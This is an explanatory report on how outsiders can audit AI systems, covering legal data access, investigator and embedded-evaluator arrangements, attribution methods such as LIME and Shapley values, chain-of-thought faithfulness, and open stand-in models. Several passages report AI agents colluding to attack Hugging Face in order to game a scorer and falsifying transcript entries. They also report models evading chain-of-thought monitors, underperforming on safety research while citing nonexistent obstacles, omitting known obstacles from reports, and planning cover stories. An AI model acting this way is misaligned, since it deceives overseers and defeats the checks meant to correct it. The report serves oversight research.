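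Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can object that a researcher's request for data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must then propose another way to provide the data. The Act has a narrow scope, so a researcher could use it to study how a social network ranks posts but not how a bank scores borrowers.

US audit rules give less access. New York City's law requires a bias audit before an employer first uses an automated hiring tool and every year afterwards, with a public summary. The audit shows whether outcomes differ between groups but not what in the tool causes the difference. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on disclosure by developers of the most advanced models. California's privacy law requires some businesses to submit risk assessments but, as Cen and Alur note, explicitly lets them withhold trade secrets.

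A lawsuit can provide more access, because a court can order a company to produce internal records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". An individual's right to an explanation does not give that person access to the system.

### What METR saw at OpenAI in August 2026

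Companies have also given investigators access without a legal order. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) try to break into software. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began to cooperate, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models. OpenAI then invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate.

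For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) mainly received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they spent six days over three visits. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free API credits to analyse the records.

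These records were good evidence of what the agents did. The investigators used them to establish that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. They could also follow how one agent handed out work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received tasks that could be traced to that agent.

Wijk and colleagues also concluded from the transcripts that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some of the agents had accidentally impossible tasks and looked for a way to trick the scorer. They wrongly believed that it would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. The conclusion about motive is less certain than the count of agents because it relies on the reasons the agents wrote down, and Casper and colleagues warn that language models' accounts of their own decisions tend to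 be unfaithful. The agents had also learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such falsified entries, all small in scale.

The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that their AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' reasoning. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one.

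The investigators corrected some mistakes because they had more time on site. They had thought the term "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. If it had kept to that plan, the error might have gone into the published report.

The investigation could not explain why the agents were inclined to behave this way. The Decoder reported that, before the visits, METR had called for investigations to determine how an agent's motives arose from its training and deployment. But neither of this investigation's main sources contained the training data or the weights, and OpenAI had excluded the earlier incidents during training. It also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thinks is probably more important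 for judging how serious the incident was.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about wording and redactions.

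### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued for this access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside evaluators had usually tested models shortly before release, and such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development.

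Anthropic gave this access to METR in October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Other evaluators get less, such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

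METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers can learn what METR concluded and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the purpose of the arrangement is for evaluators to see what the company cannot safely publish and report what they conclude from it.

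That makes the evaluator's independence important. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. It also reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against other significant business ties between evaluators and the companies they assess.

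OpenAI named four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The access it offers would allow kinds of explanation that METR's August records did not. Apollo Research will receive checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and relevant training data. Its staff could compare checkpoints to find when a behaviour first appeared, then look at what the model was learning from at that point. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will examine checkpoints and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success.

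The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but says it does not meet Altman's commitment.

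Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will start a six-week pilot assessment with OpenAI in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the pilot is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce will examine OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception and can read the models' unedited reasoning, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will publish a list of the access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

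## Explaining a system that can only be queried

Most people who have to explain a system work outside the company that built it and can only query it. Several input attribution methods need nothing more from the model. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) uses the term portability for whether a method can run without access to a model's internals. Portable methods all change the input and compare the outputs. They differ in which changes they make and how they turn the results into scores. Some also need ordinary inputs, which a customer may not have.

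### Leave-one-out removal

The lender used leave-one-out removal when it changed one field at a time on the refused loan application. A feature's score is the original output minus the output without that feature. With 20 features, this takes 21 queries, as long as the same input always produces the same output.

Many services reject a form with an empty field, so "removing" a feature often means replacing it with an ordinary value. Suppose a bank rents a model that scores card payments for fraud from 0 to 1, and a payment made abroad at 3 a.m. scores 0.9. An investigator replaces "abroad" with "at home", "3 a.m." with "midday", or both, and gets these scores:

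| Place | Midday | 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Abroad | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Removing the foreign location lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, so leave-one-out assigns it 0.6. Removing the late hour instead lowers the score to 0.5, so it gets 0.4. These add up to 1.0, although the two features together raise the score by only 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9. Alone, the foreign location adds 0.3 and the late hour adds 0.1. The other 0.3 appears only when both are present, and leave-one-out counts it twice.

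The method can also miss a feature that matters. If a lease states in two places that the deposit is refundable, an assistant will probably give the same answer with either sentence deleted, so both will score zero. Deleting the two together would show that they matter, but testing every pair among 20 sentences takes 190 more queries, and testing every group of three takes 1,140.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes several features at once and uses statistics to separate their effects. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model. The software first divides the input into parts a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of an image. It makes a large number of copies with random parts missing and queries the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the outputs,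 in which each part counts as 1 if present and 0 if missing:

estimated output = constant + score₁ × part₁ + score₂ × part₂ + …

The software chooses the constant and the scores that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ weight × (model's output − estimated output)², where weight = exp(−distance² / width²)

Distance is measured from the original input, so copies with more parts missing have less influence. The width setting controls how fast influence fades with distance. The software usually keeps only a few parts in the formula so that people can read it.

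Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of an input to explain one prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from an image network took about ten minutes. They ran both models on their own machines, but a customer who is charged per query would have to pay for every copy.

In one test of LIME, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that one prediction depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The researchers then found "Posting" in 22% of the training examples, 99% of which were labelled "Atheism". Someone with only query access could have discovered that the model relied on "Posting", but would have needed the training data to learn why.

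The fraud example has only four possible copies, so the effect of the width is easy to see. If all four copies have equal weight, A gets 0.45 and B gets 0.25. With a narrower width, a copy missing one feature might have a quarter of the original's weight, and the copy missing both a sixteenth. A then gets 0.54 and B gets 0.34. As the width shrinks further, the scores approach the leave-one-out results of 0.6 and 0.4. The model and the payment are the same throughout. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the choice of weights significantly affects how such methods divide non-linear effects, which are effects that do not simply add up, like the extra 0.3 here.

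Investigators can check the fitted formula against outputs they already have. In the second version above, the formula estimates a score of 0.01 for a midday payment at home, but the model returned 0.2. An error that large means the model does not simply add the features' effects together, so the separate feature scores will mislead anyone who uses them to predict its output for other payments.

LIME can score only the parts it starts with. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", scores for individual patches cannot explain the label, because the tone covers the whole picture.

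### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. To explain an output, investigators treat the features as players and the output as the winnings. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features keep their real values. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. In other words, the formula adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the change that i makes when it joins.

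Features A and B can be added in two orders. Adding A first raises the fraud score from 0.2 to 0.5, a change of 0.3. Adding A after B raises the score from 0.3 to 0.9, a change of 0.6. A's Shapley value is the average of these changes, 0.45. B adds 0.1 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.7, the total increase in the score, because each feature gets half of the joint effect.

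Shapley values also give credit to both copies of the repeated sentence in the lease. If the probability of the assistant's answer is 0.1 with neither copy and 0.9 with one or both, each copy gets 0.4 instead of zero.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, prove that Shapley values are the only feature scores that meet three conditions. The scores and a base value must add up to the model's output. A missing feature must score zero. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall. The proof is a good reason to prefer Shapley values over other ways of dividing the output. But it applies only after someone has decided what it means for a feature to be missing, and that decision can change the scores more than the choice of method does.

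The calculation also needs an output for every subset of the features. The number of subsets doubles with each new feature, reaching 1,048,576 for twenty features. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) therefore calls exact values infeasible for models with a relatively large number of features. Software commonly fills in the features left out of a subset with values from a set of ordinary inputs, called background data, and averages the outputs. With twenty features and 100 rows of background data, one explanation takes about 105 million queries, or about twelve days at 100 queries a second.

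Lundberg and Lee's approximation, Kernel SHAP, queries only a sample of the subsets and then fits a weighted formula, much as LIME does. Sampling 2,048 subsets for each of the same 100 rows takes 204,800 queries, or about 34 minutes at the same speed. The method gives the most weight to subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full. With 20 features, a subset containing one feature gets almost 50,000 times the weight of a subset containing ten. At the 4.5 cents per query estimated earlier for GPT-6 Astra, 204,800 queries would cost more than $9,000, so the method suits cheap scoring models better than large language models.

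### The data that query methods need

Shapley methods need background data as well as queries. Even someone who knows a model's whole formula cannot calculate Shapley values without that data. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's score is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average. The average comes from the background data, not the formula. In the invented credit model from earlier, each year in the job adds 0.5 to the log-odds of repayment and each missed payment subtracts 0.8. If the average applicant has four years in the job and one missed payment, the applicant with two years and three missed payments gets 0.5 × (2 − 4) = −1.0 for her job and −0.8 × (3 − 1) = −1.6 for her missed payments.

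A different background can change which feature ranks first. The fraud scores above used a midday payment at home as the reference. Suppose the bank instead uses payments from frequent travellers, all made at midday and half of them abroad. The base value rises to 0.35, the average of 0.2 at home and 0.5 abroad. The Shapley value of A, the foreign location, falls from 0.45 to 0.225, while that of B, the late hour, rises from 0.25 to 0.325. B now ranks first, although the model has not changed. Both rankings are correct because the two backgrounds have different average predictions. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) defines Shapley values as explaining the difference between one prediction and that average.

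Filling in missing features can also create impossible inputs. If the software fills in a 19-year-old applicant's years in her job from a background row, it may query the model about a 19-year-old who has held the same job for 25 years. The training data almost certainly contained nobody like that, so the model's output could be almost anything, and the software averages it with the rest. Avoiding this takes more data, because the investigator has to know how long 19-year-olds usually stay in a job.

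A deployer can often get background data from its own logs. A new API customer has no logs yet, and an affected person has only her own record. The customer can ask the provider for averages, which reveal less than individual records, or build a set of typical inputs from public statistics. The simplest option is to choose a single reference case and name it in the explanation, for example "compared with a midday payment at home". This also cuts the Kernel SHAP calculation from 204,800 queries to 2,048.

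### Counterfactual search

To find the smallest change that reverses a decision, the investigator lists the fields she is willing to alter and chooses how to measure the size of a change. She then tries altered inputs, usually starting with one field at a time, until the decision changes.

Suppose a lender using the credit model approves applicants whose repayment probability is at least 50%, which means log-odds of zero or more. The same applicant, whose log-odds were −0.4, would pass with one more year in her job, which raises her log-odds to 0.1 (about 52%), or with one fewer missed payment, which raises them to 0.4 (about 60%). Years and payments are different units, so to compare the sizes of the two changes, the investigator can divide each by how much that field usually varies between applicants. This again requires data about ordinary applicants. If job length typically varies by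 five years and missed payments by one, the changes measure 0.2 and 1.0, so the extra year is the smaller change.

The number of possible changes grows quickly with the number of fields changed. Ten fields with ten possible values each make ten billion combinations, but only 90 differ from the original in one field and 3,645 in two. If an investigator tries all of those and none changes the output, then any change that does must involve at least three fields.

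Counterfactual search is often the best method for a service that returns only "approved" or "refused". Leave-one-out gives a field a score of zero unless replacing that field alone reverses the decision, so every field may score zero. A search can find the boundary between the two decisions. If the service refuses an applicant with an income of 30,000 and approves her with 50,000, the investigator tries 40,000 and keeps halving the gap. Eight queries locate the boundary to within about 80, provided there is only one boundary in that range.

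The search can also return an applicant who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years in one job. Simple rules can exclude obvious cases like this, but judging whether someone earning 30,000 is likely to have savings of 200,000 requires records of real applicants. If the lender wants to give the result to the real applicant as advice, it also matters whether she could make the change.

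### Explaining one answer from a language model

Text makes part of this easier, because an investigator can delete a sentence from a prompt without inventing a replacement. Suppose an assistant reads 20 sentences from a lease and answers "yes" when a tenant asks whether she may keep a dog. Deleting the sentence about small pets lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6. The log-odds fall from ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, a drop of 1.79. The odds themselves fall from 9 to 1.5, so the sentence made them six times higher. Log-odds also show changes near certainty that are easy to miss in probabilities. For example, a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 lowers the log-odds by 2.40.

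If the service returns log-probabilities, the investigator needs 21 queries, one for the full prompt and one for each deletion. If it returns only text, she has to send each version many times and count the answers. With 100 samples for each of the two versions, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.11

so she can say that the drop is probably between 0.19 and 0.41. All 21 versions take 2,100 calls, or about $95 at 4.5 cents each. Sending each version only five times, as in the earlier $9 estimate, leaves a margin of about 0.5. That is enough to find a sentence that reverses the answer, but not one that moves it by 0.3.

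Testing 20 sentences also creates false alarms, because at a 95% confidence level about one irrelevant sentence in twenty will appear to matter by chance. The investigator can save money and reduce false alarms by sending every version 20 times, then retesting the full prompt and the three deletions with the largest drops 200 times each. This takes 1,220 calls and narrows the margin of error for those three deletions to about 0.08, though the first round may miss a sentence with a modest effect.

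Longer answers have no single "yes" to count. Picov and Goru (2026) note in *RoPE-LIME* that small changes to a prompt can greatly change the generated text, which makes comparisons of whole texts noisy. It helps to choose one property before starting, such as whether the reply tells the tenant to ask her landlord, and count how many replies have it.

Picov and Goru also tested whether removing several sentences at once works better than removing them one by one (leave-one-out). They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well it found the sentences that people had marked as necessary to answer a question. With six to eight sentences to choose from, leave-one-out scored 0.30, and a formula fitted to random combinations scored 0.55. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because the second figure comes from the best of several settings. The marked sentences are also the ones a person would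 need, which may not be the ones the model used. To save money, they calculated the scores on a small open model instead of the closed one.

### Asking the model for its reasons

The easiest way to get an explanation of a language model's answer is to ask the model for one. That explanation is another output of the same model, not a record of how it produced the answer. A reasoning model also writes a chain of thought, which is text it generates before the answer and can use in producing it. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes chains of thought that are part of the computation from those that mainly justify an answer the model has already reached. A reader cannot tell from the text alone which kind a given chain of thought is.

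Researchers can use queries to test whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. In a 2025 test of this kind by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

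*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. The rate also depended on the kind of hint. It was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, and was 53.9% for hints that invoked an expert's opinion. No single rate describes all reasoning models, so a customer who relies on a model's stated reasons should test that model with the kinds of influence she is worried about.

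The rates also depend heavily on how researchers identify acknowledgments. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched responses from the same experiment for words related to the hints. For expert-opinion hints, all but 2.4% of the responses that followed the hint contained such a word in the reasoning or the answer. The 53.9% figure came from another language model acting as judge. The word search probably overcounts acknowledgments, because a chain of thought can mention a professor without stating that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

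The word search is more useful for comparing the reasoning with the answer. Among 10,506 responses that followed a misleading hint, 32.4% mentioned the hint in both places, 55.4% only in the reasoning, and 11.8% in neither. A customer who saw only the answers would therefore have found no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of cases. The hint may not have influenced some of these responses, because Young counted every wrong answer that matched it, even if the model would have given the same answer without it.

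A model may need its written steps to reach the right answer even when those steps form an invalid derivation, as *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out in its study of models solving school mathematics problems. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a model that wrote in its chain of thought that it was hiding information from the user, and planned a cover story there. In another case, the chain of thought described the concealment as offering "a different perspective", which a reader could easily have taken at face value.

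### When the reasoning is hidden or uninformative

OpenAI withholds the full chain of thought from its API customers. Google does too, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), although its Vertex AI console displays it. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral return the full text, according to a March 2026 survey of providers in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026). Both papers say that Claude's API returns its full reasoning, but *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found in August that the API returned a summary. What the API returns may depend on the model and the settings, so customers should test their own.

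The hidden reasoning in the August study was about five times as long as the summaries. In 9 of 18 maths solutions by Claude Opus 4.8, the answer appeared in the hidden reasoning before its derivation, which suggests that the model produced some of the derivation after it already had the answer. A customer could not detect this from a summary that presented the steps in a more logical order. She also has to trust the provider to summarise honestly.

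Even the full text of a chain of thought may be becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability, as the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* uses the term, is how far the chain of thought contains incriminating information about misbehaviour. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought. In tests that instructed it to evade monitoring, it could perform badly on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol overall to break security and safety restrictions. Because the evidence comes largely from adversarial tests, it doesn't show that Astra's reasoning is usually deceptive, but a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is weaker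 evidence of good behaviour from Astra than it was from Sol.

Monitorability also depends on who or what reads the chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that a monitor can fail even when the chain of thought is faithful, if the task is too hard for the monitor to judge. Anyone who claims that a model's reasoning is easy to check should therefore say which person or software checked it.

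Comparing a system's responses to paired inputs can reveal influences that its stated reasons leave out. OpenAI researchers noticed that Astra did poor work on some safety research tasks, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. In most of those sessions, the chain of thought showed no obvious decision to underperform. The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. According to the account Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as improving AI capabilities. Marcus Williams, also quoted there, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. The comparison shows that the wording affected Astra's performance, but not why.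 A customer could run a similar test on her own tasks without seeing the model's reasoning.

OpenAI's next model has not reversed the trend. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its chain of thought better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. The newer model was also more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the model's own account of a task.

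Stated reasons are still useful as suggestions about what to test. Suppose an insurer's assistant rejects a claim and gives a missing receipt as the reason. The staff add a receipt and send the claim 100 times, and the assistant still rejects it 88 times. They then remove the receipt, delete the line showing that this is the customer's third claim this year, and send the claim another 100 times. This time the assistant rejects it 35 times. The staff needed 200 calls to learn that the stated reason was a poor guide to the assistant's decision. If adding the receipt had prevented most of the rejections, they could have relied on the explanation for this claim, but not for the next one.

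### Signs of an unreliable explanation

Repeating an explanation is the simplest check on it. LIME and Kernel SHAP choose their altered inputs at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this sampling makes LIME's results uncertain. The investigator can run the same explanation five times with different random samples and see whether the top features stay the same. If they don't, she should use more samples. If that doesn't help, she can test the service itself by sending it the same input 20 times. If its outputs vary as much as the feature scores do, the service is causing the instability, and she will need to average several outputs for each altered input.

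Unrealistic inputs are harder to notice because most software does not display them. The investigator can save the altered inputs and ask someone who knows the subject to read twenty of them. If several could not occur in practice, she should remove such inputs and recalculate the scores. Deleting a sentence from a text can leave a phrase like "this exception" with nothing to refer to, and the model's answer may change because the passage is broken. To test for this, the investigator can replace the sentence with a neutral one of similar length. If the model then gives its original answer, the gap in the text caused the earlier change.

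An investigator can check whether the scores depend on settings by recalculating them with another background, another LIME width or another way of dividing up the text. In the fraud example, the foreign location ranked first with one background and the late hour ranked first with the other, so the bank should not name either as the main cause. It can say that the payment would have scored no more than 0.5 if either feature had been ordinary, because that is true with both backgrounds.

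Shapley values should add up to the difference between the output and the base value. Checking this is popular but offers little reassurance with Kernel SHAP, which forces its scores to add up correctly even when the individual scores are wrong. A better test is to run the software on a formula with known Shapley values. With the credit model and the averages above, it should return −1.0 for the job and −1.6 for the missed payments.

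## Using an open model to explain a closed one

Explaining one answer from GPT-6 Astra by deleting sentences can take 2,100 paid calls, and no number of calls gives access to the model's activations. An investigator can avoid both problems by running the same prompt through an open model (the stand-in) on her own computer, explaining its answer, and applying that explanation to the closed model (the target). Queries to the stand-in cost almost nothing, and every method that needs weights will run on it. But the explanation is true of the target only if both models respond to the same parts of the input, and she cannot establish that from the stand-in alone.

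### Stand-ins trained to imitate the target

An investigator can make a stand-in resemble its target by training it on the target's outputs, which is called distillation. LIME does this on a small scale by fitting a formula to a model's outputs around one input. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) did it for whole scoring models that they could not query. They needed only a file of past cases with the scores, some or all of the input fields, and the actual outcomes. They used this file to train two readable models of the same type, in which each field contributes separately to the result. The "mimic" model learned to predict the scores, and the "outcome" model learned to predict the actual outcomes. If the mimic gives a field more weight than the outcome model does, the scoring model may be giving that field too much weight.

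The method recovered the right answer in two cases where Tan and colleagues could check it. A published formula for New York police stops gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 for a bulge in clothing. Tan and colleagues trained the mimic on 126,457 scored records with 40 fields, and it recovered these point values and gave every other field zero. The Chicago police released 16 fields and said their risk score used eight of them. The mimic gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex.

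COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, was harder to interpret. The model trained to mimic COMPAS assigned African Americans more risk, and white defendants less, than the model trained on actual outcomes. Tan and colleagues warn that such a difference can have several causes, including fields that COMPAS uses but the data file lacks. If the file lacked a field that affects the score and also predicts reoffending, both models would make their largest errors on the same people. Tan and colleagues checked for this overlap, and the results suggested that at least one important field was missing.

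Training an open model to imitate the target is suited to models whose inputs are a fixed list of fields. A prompt to a language model can contain anything, so investigators often use an existing open model instead. They hope that models with similar training respond to inputs in similar ways.

### How closely open models match closed ones

Chlenski and colleagues tested that hope on eleven models from four families: four Llama models, four Qwen 2.5 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They treated five as open and the other six as closed, although three of those six were Llama models with published weights. Their main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 passages, each with a true-or-false question.

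They compared the models' log-odds, because these connect what a customer can observe to what happens inside. For each input, the last layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, z. Every word t in the vocabulary has its own fixed list, uₜ. Multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results gives z · uₜ, which determines the word's log-probability:

log P(t) = z · uₜ − C

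C depends on the whole vocabulary, so a customer who receives a few log-probabilities cannot calculate it. But it is the same for every word, and subtraction removes it:

log-odds of "true" = log P(true) − log P(false) = z · (u_true − u_false) = z · v

The log-odds are therefore linear in z. If deleting a sentence changes z by Δz, the log-odds change by Δz · v. A customer can measure this change through an API without seeing z.

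Only movement of z along v affects the answer. Suppose v is (1, 0) and z is (2, 1), so the log-odds are 2. If deleting a sentence changes z to (2, 9), z moves by 8 but the log-odds stay at 2. If the deletion changes z to (0, 1) instead, z moves by 2 and the log-odds fall to 0. A deletion can therefore move z equally far in two models but change their answers differently.

Chlenski and colleagues define four kinds of agreement, which they call fidelity, and measure each with r². An r² of 1 means a straight-line formula converts one model's numbers into the other's exactly, and an r² of 0 means such a formula is no help.

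| Fidelity | What it compares | Access it needs | Median r² on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Both models' log-odds for each question | Log-probabilities from both | 0.669, open to closed |
| Attribution | The change in both models' log-odds after the same deletion | Log-probabilities from both | 0.404, open to closed |
| Mechanistic | Internal signals in both models, such as attention | Internals of both | 0.904 for average attention, open models only |
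| Cross-level | The stand-in's internal signals with the target's attributions | Internals of the stand-in, log-probabilities from the target | 0.001 for average attention, open to closed |

Attention is the mechanism that moves information between words inside these models, and an attention weight measures how much one position draws on another.

An open model's attributions accounted for about 40% of the variation in a closed model's. Randomness in the hosted models explains almost none of the shortfall, because repeated runs of the same model showed that an r² of at least 0.913 was possible for any pair despite it. Some of the agreement is trivial. Across all pairs of models, the median r² was 0.451, and it was still 0.175 after the researchers shuffled attributions among segments with the same role and position, taken from prompts matched on the correct answer and both models' answers.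 When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the median r² between open and closed models fell to 0.130.

The apparent tendency of models to agree more on answers (0.669) than on reasons (0.404) is partly an artefact. Any two competent models give positive log-odds when the answer is "true" and negative log-odds when it is "false", which by itself produces a high r² for predictions. Among questions with the answer "true" that both models got right, the open-to-closed median was only 0.188 for predictions, compared with 0.533 for attributions. Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing between candidate stand-ins, because pairs of models that scored well on it also tended to score well on attribution.

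### Attention and the "access-validity inversion"

Chlenski and colleagues call the contrast in the last two rows of the table an "access-validity inversion". Measuring attention requires access to a model's internals. Attention is similar across models, but it gave almost no information about which deletions changed a closed model's answer. Deleting sentences requires only queries and measures those changes directly. An auditor who finds that several open models attend to the same clause of a contract has therefore learned very little about why a closed model gave its answer.

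The inversion is weaker for some signals than for others. Attention weights are never negative, while a deletion can raise or lower the log-odds. Comparing attention with only the size of the effect raised r² to about 0.20. The distance a deletion moved the stand-in's z was a better predictor of the size of another model's attribution, with an r² of 0.425 for sentences in the passage. The experiments covered only leave-one-out deletion on classification tasks, where the model picks from a few fixed labels. They did not test long written answers or methods that alter a model's activations.

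A more recent tool, *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), can use a stand-in's attention to identify which values in a filled-in prompt template, such as a user's question or a retrieved document, the output uses. Its purpose is to help security software track untrusted text. The paper proves that in a standard language model a small change to a value can affect the output only through attention, but also that a model can attend heavily to a value without using it. The tool therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate use. Given another model's recorded prompt and answer, an open model could identify the values used about as accurately as the other model could itself.

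This doesn't contradict the figure of 0.001. Xu and colleagues count a value as used if the output visibly reflects it, which a careful reader could often tell from the text. They do not measure how much the answer would change without that value. The target models they treated as closed were actually open.

### Which explanations carry over

An average r² hides large differences between questions. Chlenski and colleagues examined these differences using Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o. For each question, they calculated Qwen's "support", the largest drop in the log-odds of Qwen's own answer from deleting a single sentence of the passage. In the third of questions with the highest support, the same sentence was most influential for both models 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. An investigator can make this split without querying the target, because support depends only on the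 stand-in. Screening by the stand-in's confidence did not raise the match rate for any of the twelve pairs they tried.

Some of the 82% comes from questions where the important sentence is obvious. On the same questions, picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question matched GPT-4o 63% of the time, and picking at random would have matched 29% of the time. Qwen answered "true" to most of the high-support questions. A "false" answer often depends on something the passage leaves out. For example, if a lease never mentions dogs, no single sentence explains why an assistant says they aren't allowed.

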